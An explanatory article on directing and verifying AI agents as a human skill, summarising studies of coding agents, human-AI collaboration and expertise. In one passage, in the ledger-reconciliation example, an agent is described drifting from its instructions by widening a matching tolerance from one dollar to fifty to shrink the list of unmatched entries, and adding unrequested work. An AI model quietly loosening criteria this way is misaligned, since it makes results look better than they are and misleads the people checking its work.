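# Directing and verifying AI systems as a form of human expertise

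## What directing and verifying an AI system involves

Directing an AI system means deciding what it should do, giving it the goal, context and limits, and correcting its course. Verifying means checking whether its output is right and does what the person wanted, before anyone relies on it. Both kinds of work have grown because AI systems now produce much of the text, code and analysis that people used to produce. In *What Happens to Domain Expertise as AI Expands Across Domains?*, Jarrahi (2026) describes a workflow with AI in the middle and people at either end, defining the problem and checking the answer. In this account, AI has made knowledge easier to produce, but understanding and checking it take as much effort as before. People disagree about whether defining problems and checking answers amounts to a new expertise, and about how long people will keep doing this work.

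### From prompts to agents

Between 2022 and 2024, most people used AI systems one prompt at a time. They typed a request to ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, read the answer, and decided what to do with it. Directing mostly meant phrasing the request, and verifying meant reading about a page of text. Lokshin (2026) recalls in *It was never the keyboard* that careful phrasing brought noticeably better results from GPT-4 in March 2023, but argues that this advantage is shrinking fast because newer models infer what the user means and ask when unsure.

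An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools such as files, code or a browser to carry out many steps of a job between instructions from a person. A coding agent, for instance, takes a description of a task, explores the existing code, plans an approach, runs commands and edits several files before it reports back. Such agents already existed, but the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes the models of November 2025 as an inflection point, when many much harder coding problems suddenly became solvable. By the following September, he was calling 2026 the year "agentic engineering" took off.

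Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, found that people still made most of the decisions about what to do. But each prompt led on average to around ten actions and some 2,400 words of output, and sometimes to more than a hundred actions. Some runs last far longer. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) observed 19 experienced developers working with coding agents and then analysed 102 Reddit discussion threads, where one developer described leaving agents to run "for days without interruption". Agents are not yet reliable at all kinds of work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much of the company's own research agents could do. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, they finished 46% of two-to-four-hour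 tasks without human help and failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area, the software that runs finished models. Someone who hands over an afternoon's work therefore gets back a lot of material that they only partly saw being made and that may not be sound.

### One job from start to finish

Anthropic's study illustrates expertise with an accountant who has never programmed in Python but tells the agent exactly which rules a reconciliation script must enforce, and catches the case that the script gets wrong at the month-end close. The details below are invented to extend that example. A parent company and its subsidiary each keep a ledger. Every transaction between them should appear in both, and each month the accountant matches the entries and explains any that don't match. The accountant now wants a script, a small program, to do the matching. Directing and verifying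 this work takes six steps: choosing the task, specifying it, splitting it up, handing it over, watching and correcting the agent, and checking the result to accept or reject it.

Matching is a sensible job to delegate because the rules are stable, the data are already in files, and the accountant can compare the results with last month's reconciliation, which was done by hand. Deciding whether to write off an unexplained difference is less suitable because a person will have to defend that decision to an auditor. To choose well, the accountant needs a rough idea of what agents do reliably. This is hard to judge because agents can do one task well and fail at another that looks equally difficult. The accountant also needs a sense of how long delegation takes. Developers in the threads that Park and colleagues read made some small changes themselves because describing the change would have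 taken longer than making it.

The next step is to write the specification, a statement of what the result must do and what would count as done. Here it might require the script to match on invoice number and never on amount alone, tolerate a one-dollar difference for currency rounding, allow for one payment that settles several invoices, and list every unmatched entry separately. Writing this takes no Python, but it does take a clear idea of what one wants, which people often lack at the start, as *Compass vs Railway Tracks* (2026) notes from earlier research on crowdsourcing. The same study compared how professionals specify long jobs for an AI and for a colleague, and found that they gave the AI prescriptive instructions and the colleague much more freedom. This partly makes sense, because a colleague in the finance department already knows that the subsidiary enters invoices a day late,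 while the agent will have that information only if the accountant writes it down or the files happen to show it.

Task decomposition means splitting the job into parts that the accountant can hand over and check one by one. The script has to read both files, match the entries and report the leftovers. Once it has read the files, the accountant can count the rows and compare the totals with the ledgers before matching begins, since matching could hide a mistake. The accountant must know where the job produces an intermediate result that can be tested. One developer quoted by Park and colleagues breaks work into smaller pieces for an agent than for manual coding, and another writes a one-line definition of "done" before the agent starts.

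Handing over the work involves setting permissions as well as giving instructions. The accountant gives the agent copies of the ledgers, keeps the originals out of its reach, and decides what it may do without asking. The handover has changed more than any other step since the days of autopilots and industrial robots. In the engineer Thomas Sheridan's classic account of how people supervise such machines, the supervisor makes a plan and then translates it into commands the machine can execute. Park and colleagues found that with coding agents the translation was often unnecessary, because the plan, in ordinary language, already serves as the instruction. This is why an accountant who doesn't know Python can do the job. It also means that a gap in the plan carries over into the work, because there is no programmer to ask about it.

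While the agent runs, the accountant can watch or do something else. Park and colleagues treat waiting as a separate stage, during which some developers instruct other agents and at least one watches YouTube. Those who watch the agent look for drift, because agents sometimes alter the criteria they were given or add work that nobody requested. Suppose forty entries fail to match, and the agent widens the tolerance from one dollar to fifty, which shrinks the list to three. An accountant who is following along can stop the agent at that point and restate the rule, but only if they recognise that the shorter list is the worse result.

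The last step is to check the script, because running without an error message is little evidence that it works. The accountant can run it on last month's ledgers and compare the output with the reconciliation done by hand, plant a false entry to see whether the script finds it, and look closely at the last day of the month. An invoice that the parent enters on 31 March and the subsidiary on 1 April is a timing difference, which accountants carry forward, but a script that looks at one month at a time will report it as missing in both March and April. *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI* (Rousse and Scapini, 2026) describes a real case of such checking. "Maya", an accountant at a restaurant chain, used ChatGPT to write code for a revenue dashboard in software she had never used. She compared the output with her own Excel reports and the company's accounting system, and found that it gave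 figures for a whole fiscal year when she had asked for particular days.

If the accountant finds a fault, they send the work back with a correction or fix it by hand, then check again. Many developers also record the lesson in a file that the agent will read next time, and the rule about 31 March belongs in such a file. People seem to be most concerned with checking. In the first thirty threads they coded, Park and colleagues marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work, compared with 204 about planning and 73 about watching the agent run. These counts come from forum threads chosen because they were rich in such discussion, so they are weak evidence of how people divide their time.

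### Knowing the tool, knowing the subject, judging the result

The ledger job draws on three kinds of knowledge that discussions of "AI skills" often run together. The first is knowledge of the tool, such as knowing that an agent tends to fill gaps by guessing and to lose track of its goal during a long session. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) calls for this kind of knowledge when it says that people who delegate should be able to communicate reliably with AI systems, evaluate their capabilities and identify their failure modes, the recurring ways in which they go wrong. The second is knowledge of the subject, or domain expertise, which is how the accountant knows about timing differences.

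Judging the result draws on both but is a separate skill. An excellent accountant may approve a tidy report without checking it closely, and a careful tester may find the fault in a script without being able to read code. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026), a proposal for training software engineers, lists verification separately from specifying and delegating, and includes in it detecting "plausible-but-wrong outputs" and designing tests. A finished product is weak evidence that the person using the AI exercised judgement. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), people who knew the field tended to split the task, steer the AI and review its output critically, while novices tended to paste the task in, defer to the AI and skim the output. The more the person led, the less complete the work was at the end of the session (a correlation of −0.59), but the better the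 person understood it (+0.73).

The three are hard to separate in practice, which affects the evidence. Anthropic's study rates users' expertise by how precisely they frame directions, what they ask the agent to verify, and whether they usually correct the agent or it corrects them. The company interprets a high rating as command of the subject. But someone with only a moderate grasp of accounting and a talent for directing agents might well score high on all three signals.

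### What economists mean by expertise

In everyday use, expertise is the knowledge or competence that a person needs to reach some goal. It has economic relevance only if the goal has market value and the expertise is scarce, according to lecture slides by Autor and Thompson (2026) in *Expertise*. They compare American crossing guards, who earn a median of $36,370 a year, with air traffic controllers, who earn $137,380. Both make quick, life-or-death decisions to prevent collisions, as Noema's *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* points out. But the crossing guard's expertise is less scarce, because most adults could start that job with little training, while very few could start as an air traffic controller.

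In the 2025 paper behind the slides, Autor and Thompson say that expertise in this sense earns a premium and is a barrier to entry. Tasks that practically every worker can perform, such as greeting customers, don't count as expertise, however useful they are. A skill that everyone picks up easily wouldn't count either. If any accountant could learn to direct an agent in an afternoon, the whole profession might get more done, but no accountant would earn more for having the skill, which is roughly what happened with searching the web.

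The same test applies to new kinds of work, which pay better, according to MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?*, because they require expertise that is both novel and scarce. Expertise in directing and verifying could lack either quality. It might be scarce only because accounting expertise is scarce, in which case the market is still paying for accounting. The histories of human computers and of spreadsheets show that earlier tools changed which part of a job was scarce more than once. According to *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026), accounting software took over filing and basic arithmetic and left people the complex reconciliation, which the accountant's script is now beginning to take over. The paper also warns that new expertise typically benefits different workers from those whose old expertise has lost its value.

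### Four views

Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, argue that working with AI is a separate ability, because the people in their data who did best alone did not always do best with an AI. Rousse and Scapini describe a similar idea, "orchestration expertise", as a new form of expertise that still depends on familiarity with a field.

Lokshin, an economist at the World Bank, argues that knowledge of the subject matters most and that training in digital skills becomes less useful with each new model. In its study, Anthropic similarly attributes success with its agent to understanding the problem and gives little weight to a background in coding.

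Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling exponentially, while people have limited time to check the results. In their account, checking therefore becomes the scarce resource, and income shifts towards whoever can verify results and insure others against errors.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly as early as 2027. If that happens, directing and verifying AI systems would be a temporary human role, because AI would do both better.

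Lokshin disagrees with Riedl and Weidmann about whether the ability transfers between fields. If someone who directs agents well in accounting can also do so in law, with only a modest knowledge of law, then directing agents is a skill separate from knowledge of the subject. Catalini and colleagues disagree with Patel about whether AI can check AI, warning that it creates false confidence because the system that checks shares blind spots with the system that did the work. Some developers in the Reddit threads already have models from different companies review one another's code, on the theory that their blind spots differ. How long the skill takes to learn matters to everyone who expects to benefit from it. Some of the disagreement is only about timing, since knowledge of accounting could determine who uses agents well in 2026 and matter much less by 2031.

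## The view that working with AI is a skill of its own

If working with AI is a separate skill, how well people work alone shouldn't be enough to predict how well they work with an AI. People should also get better at it with practice, and the ability should carry over across different kinds of tasks. Ikram, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Principal Trait Analysis*, take the last two requirements from education researchers, who expect any skill to meet them. Most of the evidence so far concerns the first requirement.

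### Two abilities from one set of answers

The November 2026 version of Riedl and Weidmann's paper is the most careful attempt to separate the two abilities. They reanalysed answers from ChatBench, a 2025 dataset in which Chang and colleagues compared people, AI models and the two together. The dataset contains 11,008 answers from 667 people to 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered at least three questions alone and later nine with a chatbot, earning ten cents for every right answer. The chatbot, chosen at random, was either GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in 2024, or Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model from Meta.

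People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone and 39% for Llama alone. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's scores by 24 percentage points and working with Llama raised them by 16. The Llama result is more surprising because Llama alone did worse than people alone.

Raw scores can't show who is good at working with AI, because some people draw harder questions than others and a chatbot helps much more with some questions than with others. Riedl and Weidmann therefore use item response theory, a statistical method common in standardised testing. It places people and questions on one scale, so that the chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. A person with solo ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly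 with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)). This probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 88% when it is two units higher.

For answers given with a chatbot, the model uses a second difficulty, β + γ, where γ is the change in difficulty for everyone who has AI help. It also uses a second ability, κ, which is how well a person performs with an AI system, estimated separately from θ, how well they perform alone. If nearly everyone gets a physics question right with GPT-4o because GPT-4o can answer it, the model treats the question as easy, and a correct answer is only weak evidence of a high κ. The differences that remain between people are differences in κ, or collaborative ability. Suppose two people do equally well alone, but with the chatbot one gets eight of nine questions right and the other gets five of nine, on questions of the same difficulty.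 They have the same θ, and the first probably has a higher κ.

Each person's estimate is uncertain because luck matters a great deal with so few questions. The model allows for this by pulling each estimate towards the average. Riedl and Weidmann make claims only about the whole group, not about where any individual ranks.

A statistical model that gave each person two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, predicted unseen answers clearly better than a model with one. The correlation between the two abilities was 0.34 in the full sample. It was 0.64, the highest figure in the paper, among people who had answered six questions alone, which allows a more precise estimate. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that the other predicts, so at 0.64 solo ability predicts 41% of the differences in collaborative ability and leaves 59% unpredicted.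 Riedl and Weidmann more cautiously use the top of the margin of error, 0.79, and conclude that solo ability fails to predict at least 38% of the differences.

The people with six solo questions answered them in two batches, and ability in the first batch correlated with ability in the second at 0.82 (margin of error 0.61 to 0.98). If working with AI drew on exactly the same ability, its correlation with solo ability should be about as high, but it was 0.64 (0.48 to 0.79). Collaborative ability is therefore probably distinct from solo ability, but the margins of error overlap, so it's hard to tell how distinct.

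The chatbots also narrowed the gap between strong and weak performers. The variance in ability shrank by 59%, partly because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve. An advantage in unaided ability made less than half as much difference with a chatbot as without one. If this held at work, differences between colleagues would depend more on skill with AI than they do now, and less on unaided ability.

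### Skill or copying

A sceptic could reply that collaborative ability is mostly a willingness to copy the AI's answers. Without directing or verifying anything, someone who pasted every question into GPT-4o and accepted each reply would have scored about 71%, which is well above the average for people working alone.

Riedl and Weidmann have good evidence that people did more than this. Participants beat their solo results even on questions that the chatbot usually got wrong by itself, and those who did well with AI on these questions also tended to do well with it on the ones it could solve (a correlation of 0.80). Some participants had to give a provisional answer before they could consult the chatbot, and in 1,395 cases only one of the two answers was right. For these cases, Riedl and Weidmann added the share of right first answers that people kept to the share of right AI answers that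 they adopted. Someone who always deferred to the AI would score 1 (0 + 1), as would someone who chose by coin flip (0.5 + 0.5). The participants scored 1.47, so they had some sense of which answer to trust. Researchers use the term "calibrated reliance" for accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

A 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which the paper uses as a contrast, suggests that being able to talk to the AI matters. In it, 1,621 people judged whether book or beer reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. Some worked alone. Others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and in some cases an explanation, but couldn't ask it anything. When the AI was right, people with its advice did 6 to 25 percentage points better than people without it, depending on the task. When it was wrong, they did 11 to 14 points worse,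 and they did worse on all 23 questions that it got wrong. Perhaps the people in ChatBench avoided such losses because they could ask the chatbot for its reasoning or point out a mistake.

This comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different tasks and different kinds of AI. Participants in the 2021 experiment also saw an answer that was certainly wrong, whereas the questions that the AI "could not solve" in ChatBench are those it got right no more than half the time in separate tests, so some participants may have received the right answer in their own conversation. Riedl and Weidmann make a stricter calculation, using the chatbot's success rate on each question and including only questions that both partners would probably get wrong alone. On these questions, people with high collaborative ability did seven points better than they would have if a right answer from either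 partner had always prevailed. That is the best sign in the paper that conversation can produce answers neither side already had, but the margin of error runs from 0.2 to 13.5 points.

Using questions that an AI can often answer alone creates a deeper problem. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, who are designing their own test of AI use, call it the "AI floor" in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026). A question's floor is the success rate of the best effortless strategy, such as pasting in the task and sending back the reply. People without any skill can use that strategy, so a high floor hides the difference between them and everyone else. By the paper's formula, a question of medium difficulty for the test-taker loses two thirds of its information about them if the floor is 50%, and more than four fifths if it is 70%. Peh and colleagues note that Riedl and Weidmann did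 not screen their questions for this. Current models would answer nearly all of them correctly, so repeating the study today would mostly measure whether people paste in the question and accept the reply.

Riedl and Weidmann expect the opposite, that stronger models will make collaborative ability more valuable. They found that this ability helped more on questions the chatbot tended to get right, but a willingness to accept right answers would produce the same pattern. Their analysis of harm provides a better argument. By their estimate, people who would have been right alone went wrong with GPT-4o in 8.6% of cases, and most of these involved questions GPT-4o could answer correctly. A more accurate model won't prevent that kind of mistake, because it comes from how people ask for the answer or what they do with it.

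### Knowing what the AI knows

Riedl and Weidmann think part of the skill is theory of mind, psychologists' term for working out what someone else knows, believes and wants. They had an AI model rate each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of it, such as giving background the chatbot lacked, saying how much they themselves knew, or asking whether the chatbot could be wrong. The accountant who tells an agent that the subsidiary enters invoices a day late is doing something similar. People with higher ratings did better with AI, but their ratings had no clear link to how well they did alone. The chatbot's replies also tended to be better on questions where a person showed more of this behaviour than usual.

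The link is modest, with a correlation of 0.22 between theory of mind and the part of collaborative ability that solo ability doesn't predict. It is also hard to interpret, because the theory-of-mind ratings come from the same messages that produced the chatbot's replies. A clear and complete prompt could get a high rating and a good answer even if its writer gave no thought to what information the chatbot had. Participants also got credit for greeting or thanking the chatbot, although the link was stronger on a narrower measure that excluded these courtesies. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for message length and spelling, among other things, but accept that they can't show cause and effect.

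A small forecasting study gives some preliminary support. Ming (2026), in *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, asked teams of three to estimate the chances of events that people were betting on at Polymarket, a prediction market. Some teams had an AI model and some did not, and Ming analysed the individual forecasts of 77 people. The score measures error, so lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time scores 25. People without AI averaged 14.7 and the AI models alone averaged 5.5. Ming then divided the people with AI by how they had used it:

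| How people used the model | Number of people | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned back and forth with it | 9 | 3.8 |
| Mostly adopted its answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| Used it to check a guess they had already made | 9 | 31.7 |

The first group came close to the market's score of 3.5. Among people with AI, those who scored higher on a questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives made smaller errors (a correlation of −0.32), while cognitive ability test scores barely predicted accuracy. Ming calls the study a pilot and is planning a larger one. Two of the groups have only nine members each, Ming formed all three after the fact, and people on the same team discussed their forecasts, so their results aren't independent. Perspective-taking predicted accuracy even more strongly among people without AI, so it looks like a general advantage in forecasting. Riedl and Weidmann found no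 clear advantage from perspective-taking for people working alone.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *A paradox of AI fluency*, studied what skilled users do in ordinary conversations. They had AI models label about 27,000 ChatGPT conversations from May 2023 to July 2025 for the user's fluency, the difficulty of the task and any failures. The most fluent users refined their goals and questioned the output in 93% of conversations, and the least fluent in under 1%. Yet 64% of the fluent users' conversations contained some failure, compared with 24% for the least fluent. Fluent users attempted harder tasks, and their failures were easier to see because they objected when something went wrong. The least fluent users often left with an answer that missed the point and gave no sign of noticing.

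Part of this pattern may come from the labels. People can show that they are good at correcting an AI only when it makes a mistake, so users are more likely to be rated highly fluent when a conversation contains a visible failure. Potts and Sudhof also didn't measure what people knew about the subject. An accountant with little experience of AI will still object to a wrong answer about accounting. Anthropic's study of Claude Code attributes similar behaviour to knowledge of the subject.

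### Getting better with practice

Rousse and Scapini think people who already know a field develop orchestration expertise in three stages. They adapt Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus's model, in which learners begin by following rules and end by responding intuitively.

In the first stage, awakening, people realise that their existing instincts no longer fit the work. Maya, the restaurant accountant, reached this point when her employer gave her three months to build her dashboard in Power BI, a data-visualisation program. In the long middle stage, calibration, people learn through practice what the AI does well and badly. They experiment where mistakes do little harm, check its output against records they already trust, ask it how to do things as well as telling it to do them, and compare notes with other users. Maya began by pasting in ChatGPT's code, which didn't work. She made progress once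 she started asking what steps she needed to take, and a financial controller in Mexico City she met through a WhatsApp group helped her structure the data.

In the third stage, reimagination, people ask whether the work should keep its present form. Rousse and Scapini give the example of Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who built an app that adds pictures of the dishes to a photographed restaurant menu. Karpathy then found that Google's Gemini could do this directly and concluded that the app shouldn't exist.

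Maya's story partly supports the idea of a separate skill. She already had fifteen years of experience in restaurant accounting when her first attempts failed, so accounting knowledge can't explain why her later ones succeeded. The difference was how she worked with ChatGPT, along with anything she had learned about Power BI. But she caught ChatGPT's errors because she knew the accounts. Her story is also a single case, from a consulting job that one of the two authors led. They leave open whether orchestration will last or is a step towards fuller automation.

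*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), a report published in March, provides broader evidence on practice. Anthropic sampled conversations with its AI model, Claude, from one week in February 2026. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone who had joined since, and had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded. The longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often. They might have brought easier tasks, so Anthropic compared users within narrow categories of request, such as corporate financial analysis, and the gap fell to about 3 points. When Anthropic also controlled for the version of Claude, the type of use and the user's country, the gap was about 4 points. The longer-standing users were also 8.7 percentage points less likely to just give Claude an instruction and leave it to do the work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's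 new data shows AI skill builds over time*.

That headline goes further than the study's evidence. Anthropic compared different people at one moment instead of following the same people over time. Early adopters may have been more technical from the start, and many people who got poor results had probably stopped using Claude before February. Anthropic acknowledges both possibilities. It controlled for differences in the tasks people bring, but this can't rule out that longer-standing users were already better on their first day.

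Using Claude as the judge could bias the result in either direction. Claude had only the transcript, so it would miss cases where a script looked fine but later failed at the month-end close. If newer users more often accept bad answers without complaint, as Potts and Sudhof's findings suggest, Claude may have counted some of their failures as successes, and the real gap would be larger than 4 points. If Claude tends to rate the back-and-forth style that experienced users prefer more favorably, the real gap would be smaller. Even if the 4-point gap is accurate, it is modest, although the newer group includes people with up to six months of practice.

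Ikram and colleagues tracked people's habits over time and found no clear trend. They used AI models to identify recurring habits in 1,540 sessions between students and an AI tutor, and in 2,774 sessions between professional developers and coding agents. Among the developers, knowing these habits slightly improved predictions of whether a session would succeed, explaining another 3% of the variation beyond the roughly 6% explained by past success. Among 171 students, the habits helped explain exam marks in one semester but not reliably in the next. The researchers therefore caution against calling these habits skills. The student results are weak evidence either way, because an exam measures what students learned, and a habit that gets an assignment done quickly with AI may teach them very little.

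### What would settle the question

None of this work shows that the ability carries over from one field to another, the point on which Riedl and Weidmann disagree with Lokshin. Each ChatBench participant answered questions from only one of the three fields, so Riedl and Weidmann can't tell whether someone who works well with AI on physics would also do so on moral reasoning. Each participant also used only one chatbot, and nobody knows whether the same people would have done well with a different one.

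A decisive study would give the same people work in a field they know and in one they don't. Accountants and lawyers, for example, could each reconcile ledgers and review contracts, with and without a current AI agent. Suppose two accountants know equally much about accounting and equally little about law, but one gets better results with an agent on the ledgers. If working with AI is a general skill, that accountant should usually get better results with an agent on the contracts too. If the apparent skill is really subject knowledge, the advantage should disappear outside accounting.

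The tasks would have to be ones the agent fails without skilled direction. Peh and colleagues propose checking this in advance by running the effortless strategies many times. It takes 29 runs with no passes to be 95% confident that a strategy succeeds less than 10% of the time. The designers would have to repeat the runs whenever the model changes. Peh and colleagues would also switch the AI off at the end and ask people about the work they had just handed in, to check whether they understood it. To measure verification, they would count both the errors people caught and the correct statements they wrongly changed, because anyone can catch every error by rejecting everything.

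Their own test supplies every fact a task requires, so that subject knowledge doesn't affect the score. This is a fair way to find out whether people with the same information differ in how they use AI. To settle the argument with those who think subject knowledge matters most, researchers would need to let that knowledge vary and measure it separately.

Specialists should judge the results without knowing who produced the work or how. To distinguish learning from selection, the researchers would have to follow people for months, assign some of them at random to extra practice, and switch everyone to a different model partway through. If the people with more practice kept their lead on the new model and in the unfamiliar field, that would be strong evidence that they had learned a skill. The study would be expensive because each participant would need to do many tasks, since scores on realistic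 work depend heavily on which tasks a person gets. The designers would also need spare tasks, because new models might be able to do some of the original ones without help by the end of the study.

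## The view that knowledge of the subject matters most

Some economists and AI researchers think that directing and checking AI systems draws mostly on knowledge of the field. An accountant who knows how ledgers go wrong can write a good specification for an AI agent and catch a faulty script it produces. The agent only gives the accountant a new way to use that knowledge. On this view, a firm that wants better results from AI should look for people who know its business and spend little on teaching them to use AI.

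### Lokshin's argument

Lokshin responds to policy reports that treat weak digital skills as the main barrier to AI in developing countries. If newer models remove that barrier by themselves, the remaining difference between people is whether they know what to ask and can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Lokshin illustrates this with the example of writing a paper on astropaleontology with help from a very knowledgeable colleague. An outsider asks whether there are dinosaurs on Jupiter, learns that there are not, and has no idea what to ask next. A planetary scientist asks how well the Webb telescope can detect methane on planets around other stars, and each answer leads to another question. The example makes asking look harder than it is, because the outsider could ask which problems in the field are unsolved. The outsider would still struggle to tell whether the reply was good, so the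 argument is more convincing about judging answers than about asking questions.

Lokshin cites *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2023), a five-month trial with 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs, some of whom were randomly chosen to receive a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp. The trial found no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well gained just over 15%, while the weaker ones did about 8% worse. Lokshin says that the weaker owners didn't know enough to ask anything specific. But Otis and colleagues found that the gap came from which advice the owners chose and how they carried it out, not from differences in the questions or the advice. That supports Lokshin's emphasis on judgement, though past performance is a rough measure of knowledge, since a successful owner may also have more money to act on good advice.

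Other experiments seem to contradict Lokshin, because AI helped the least skilled people most. In one by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, summarised by Brookings, AI assistance improved the performance of novice and low-skilled customer service agents by 34% but barely affected the most experienced. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does Generative AI Narrow Education-Based Productivity Gaps?*, found that AI narrowed the gap between more and less educated adults on a business problem.

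Lokshin replies that structured tasks like these will probably be fully automated, so they are a poor guide to what people should learn next. The experiments can't confirm this forecast. A simpler answer is that Cruces and colleagues deliberately gave their 1,174 participants a general task, so it couldn't show what knowledge of a particular field is worth. The education gap also remained in a follow-up exercise without AI.

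### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's study of Claude Code has far more data on people doing their own work. It covers roughly 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Anthropic had a Claude model read each transcript and label what happened, but didn't test or interview the users.

The model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Planning decisions cover what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions include which files to change and which commands to run. In the ledger job, allowing a one-dollar difference for rounding would be a planning decision, and choosing the Python function that applies the rule an execution decision. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions.

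The model also rated each user's expertise on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating applies only to the current task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust counts as a beginner. A typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Much of this difference comes from other factors, such as the kind of work and the version of Claude. Once Anthropic controlled for these, each step up the scale was associated with 9% more actions, which compounds to about 40% more from novice to expert.

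Anthropic measured success in two main ways. A session counted as a "judged success" if the model rated the user as having achieved their goal. "Verified success" also required hard evidence in the transcript, such as passing tests, work committed to the project's permanent record, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session was "in trouble" if it showed clear signs of failure, such as errors, repeated attempts or a frustrated user.

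| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up after trouble, with no code written | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

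Anthropic compared success rates between sessions from the same month that involved the same kind of work, the same subject and similar value, which it estimated from prices for freelance jobs. It also compared software workers separately from everyone else. Experts still did better, and they recovered more often even though their troubled sessions tended to involve harder problems. Many sessions that achieve their goal probably leave no hard evidence of it, so the low rates of verified success don't mean that experts usually fail.

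A background in programming mattered much less. Anthropic could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions. In sessions that changed any code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for other people. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven percentage points of software workers, and managers did slightly better than software workers.

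This is good evidence that people can get working software from an agent without being programmers, but it doesn't show that a typical accountant could. Accountants who choose to use a coding agent are probably more technical than their colleagues, and they pick tasks they think they can manage. They also tend to bring problems from their own field, where they can recognize a right answer.

### How much knowledge is enough

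In Anthropic's data, verified success rises by at least 13 points from novice to intermediate, and by at most five more from intermediate to expert. Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of a field brings most of the gain and that deep specialisation adds only a little.

This may be because the agent already knows a lot about accounting in general but doesn't know what this company wants. Someone who has never reconciled two ledgers may not realise that matching on amount alone is dangerous. An accountant with two years' experience will write a rule against it and notice when the agent breaks that rule. Another twenty years might add little to an ordinary reconciliation, because the agent can supply most of the remaining knowledge.

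An experiment at IG, a British financial technology company, also suggests that people need a minimum of relevant knowledge. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked three groups of employees to plan and write articles, and gave some people in each group an AI tool. The groups were web analysts, who regularly write articles for the company's website (Fortune, 2026), marketing specialists, who do related work, and data scientists and software developers, who do unrelated work. AI narrowed the gap with the web analysts more for the marketing specialists than for the data scientists and developers. It also helped more with planning the articles than with writing them.

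The technologists probably knew the most about AI, so general technical skill did not make up for their distance from the work. The result also avoids one weakness of Anthropic's study, because the researchers judged people's knowledge by their jobs and not by how they talked to the AI. But it comes from one company, and agents have improved greatly since. It also complicates the idea that people plan while AI executes, since the AI tool helped outsiders more with planning.

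Anthropic may also be underestimating the value of deep expertise. A typical session has only about four exchanges, which gives the model little evidence for telling an intermediate user from an expert. If the model often confuses the two, the measured difference between them will be smaller than the real one. Also, 91% of intermediate users already achieve at least partial success, so experts have little room to do better on that measure.

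A bigger problem is that the transcript ends before anyone relies on the result. Suppose an accountant with moderate experience approves the ledger script after it passes its tests. The session counts as a verified success, even if the script mishandles the invoice from 31 March and nobody notices until the audit. An expert who saw the problem and fixed it would get the same score. Some work has no test to pass. The developer Lalit Maganti, whom Willison quotes, argues that expertise alone isn't enough in software design because no objective check can settle which design is right.

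A small experiment shows how a finished product can hide differences in what people know. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) tested 54 computer science students on web programming and then asked them to build a variant of tic-tac-toe. Some used an agent that edited the code directly. Others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to do most of the programming themselves. With the agent, students who knew little wrote programs as accurate as those of students who knew a lot. But the more knowledgeable students were better at answering questions about what was in the code and how it worked, whichever tool they used.

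The students then had to add features without the agent. Among those who had used it for the first task, background knowledge did not predict how well they did. So knowledge helped them understand their program, but did not clearly improve what they produced. With so few students, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The agent also ran on GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, and none of the students had the deep expertise of a senior professional.

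Deep expertise is therefore probably worth less than it used to be for routine jobs with clear tests, because someone with a working knowledge can now get almost the same result. It should be worth more where mistakes are subtle and appear late, but transcripts can't show how much more. Anthropic says it will watch for a fall in the advantage of expertise, which would suggest that models were beginning to supply the judgement themselves. Its data end in April 2026, and the findings may already be out of date for newer models.

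### The circularity problem

Anthropic says that the experts in its study succeed because they understand the problem. But its model identified expertise by signs such as precise directions and requests for checks, which also indicate skill in directing and verifying AI. The finding could therefore mean only that people who direct and check AI well get better results, which neither side disputes.

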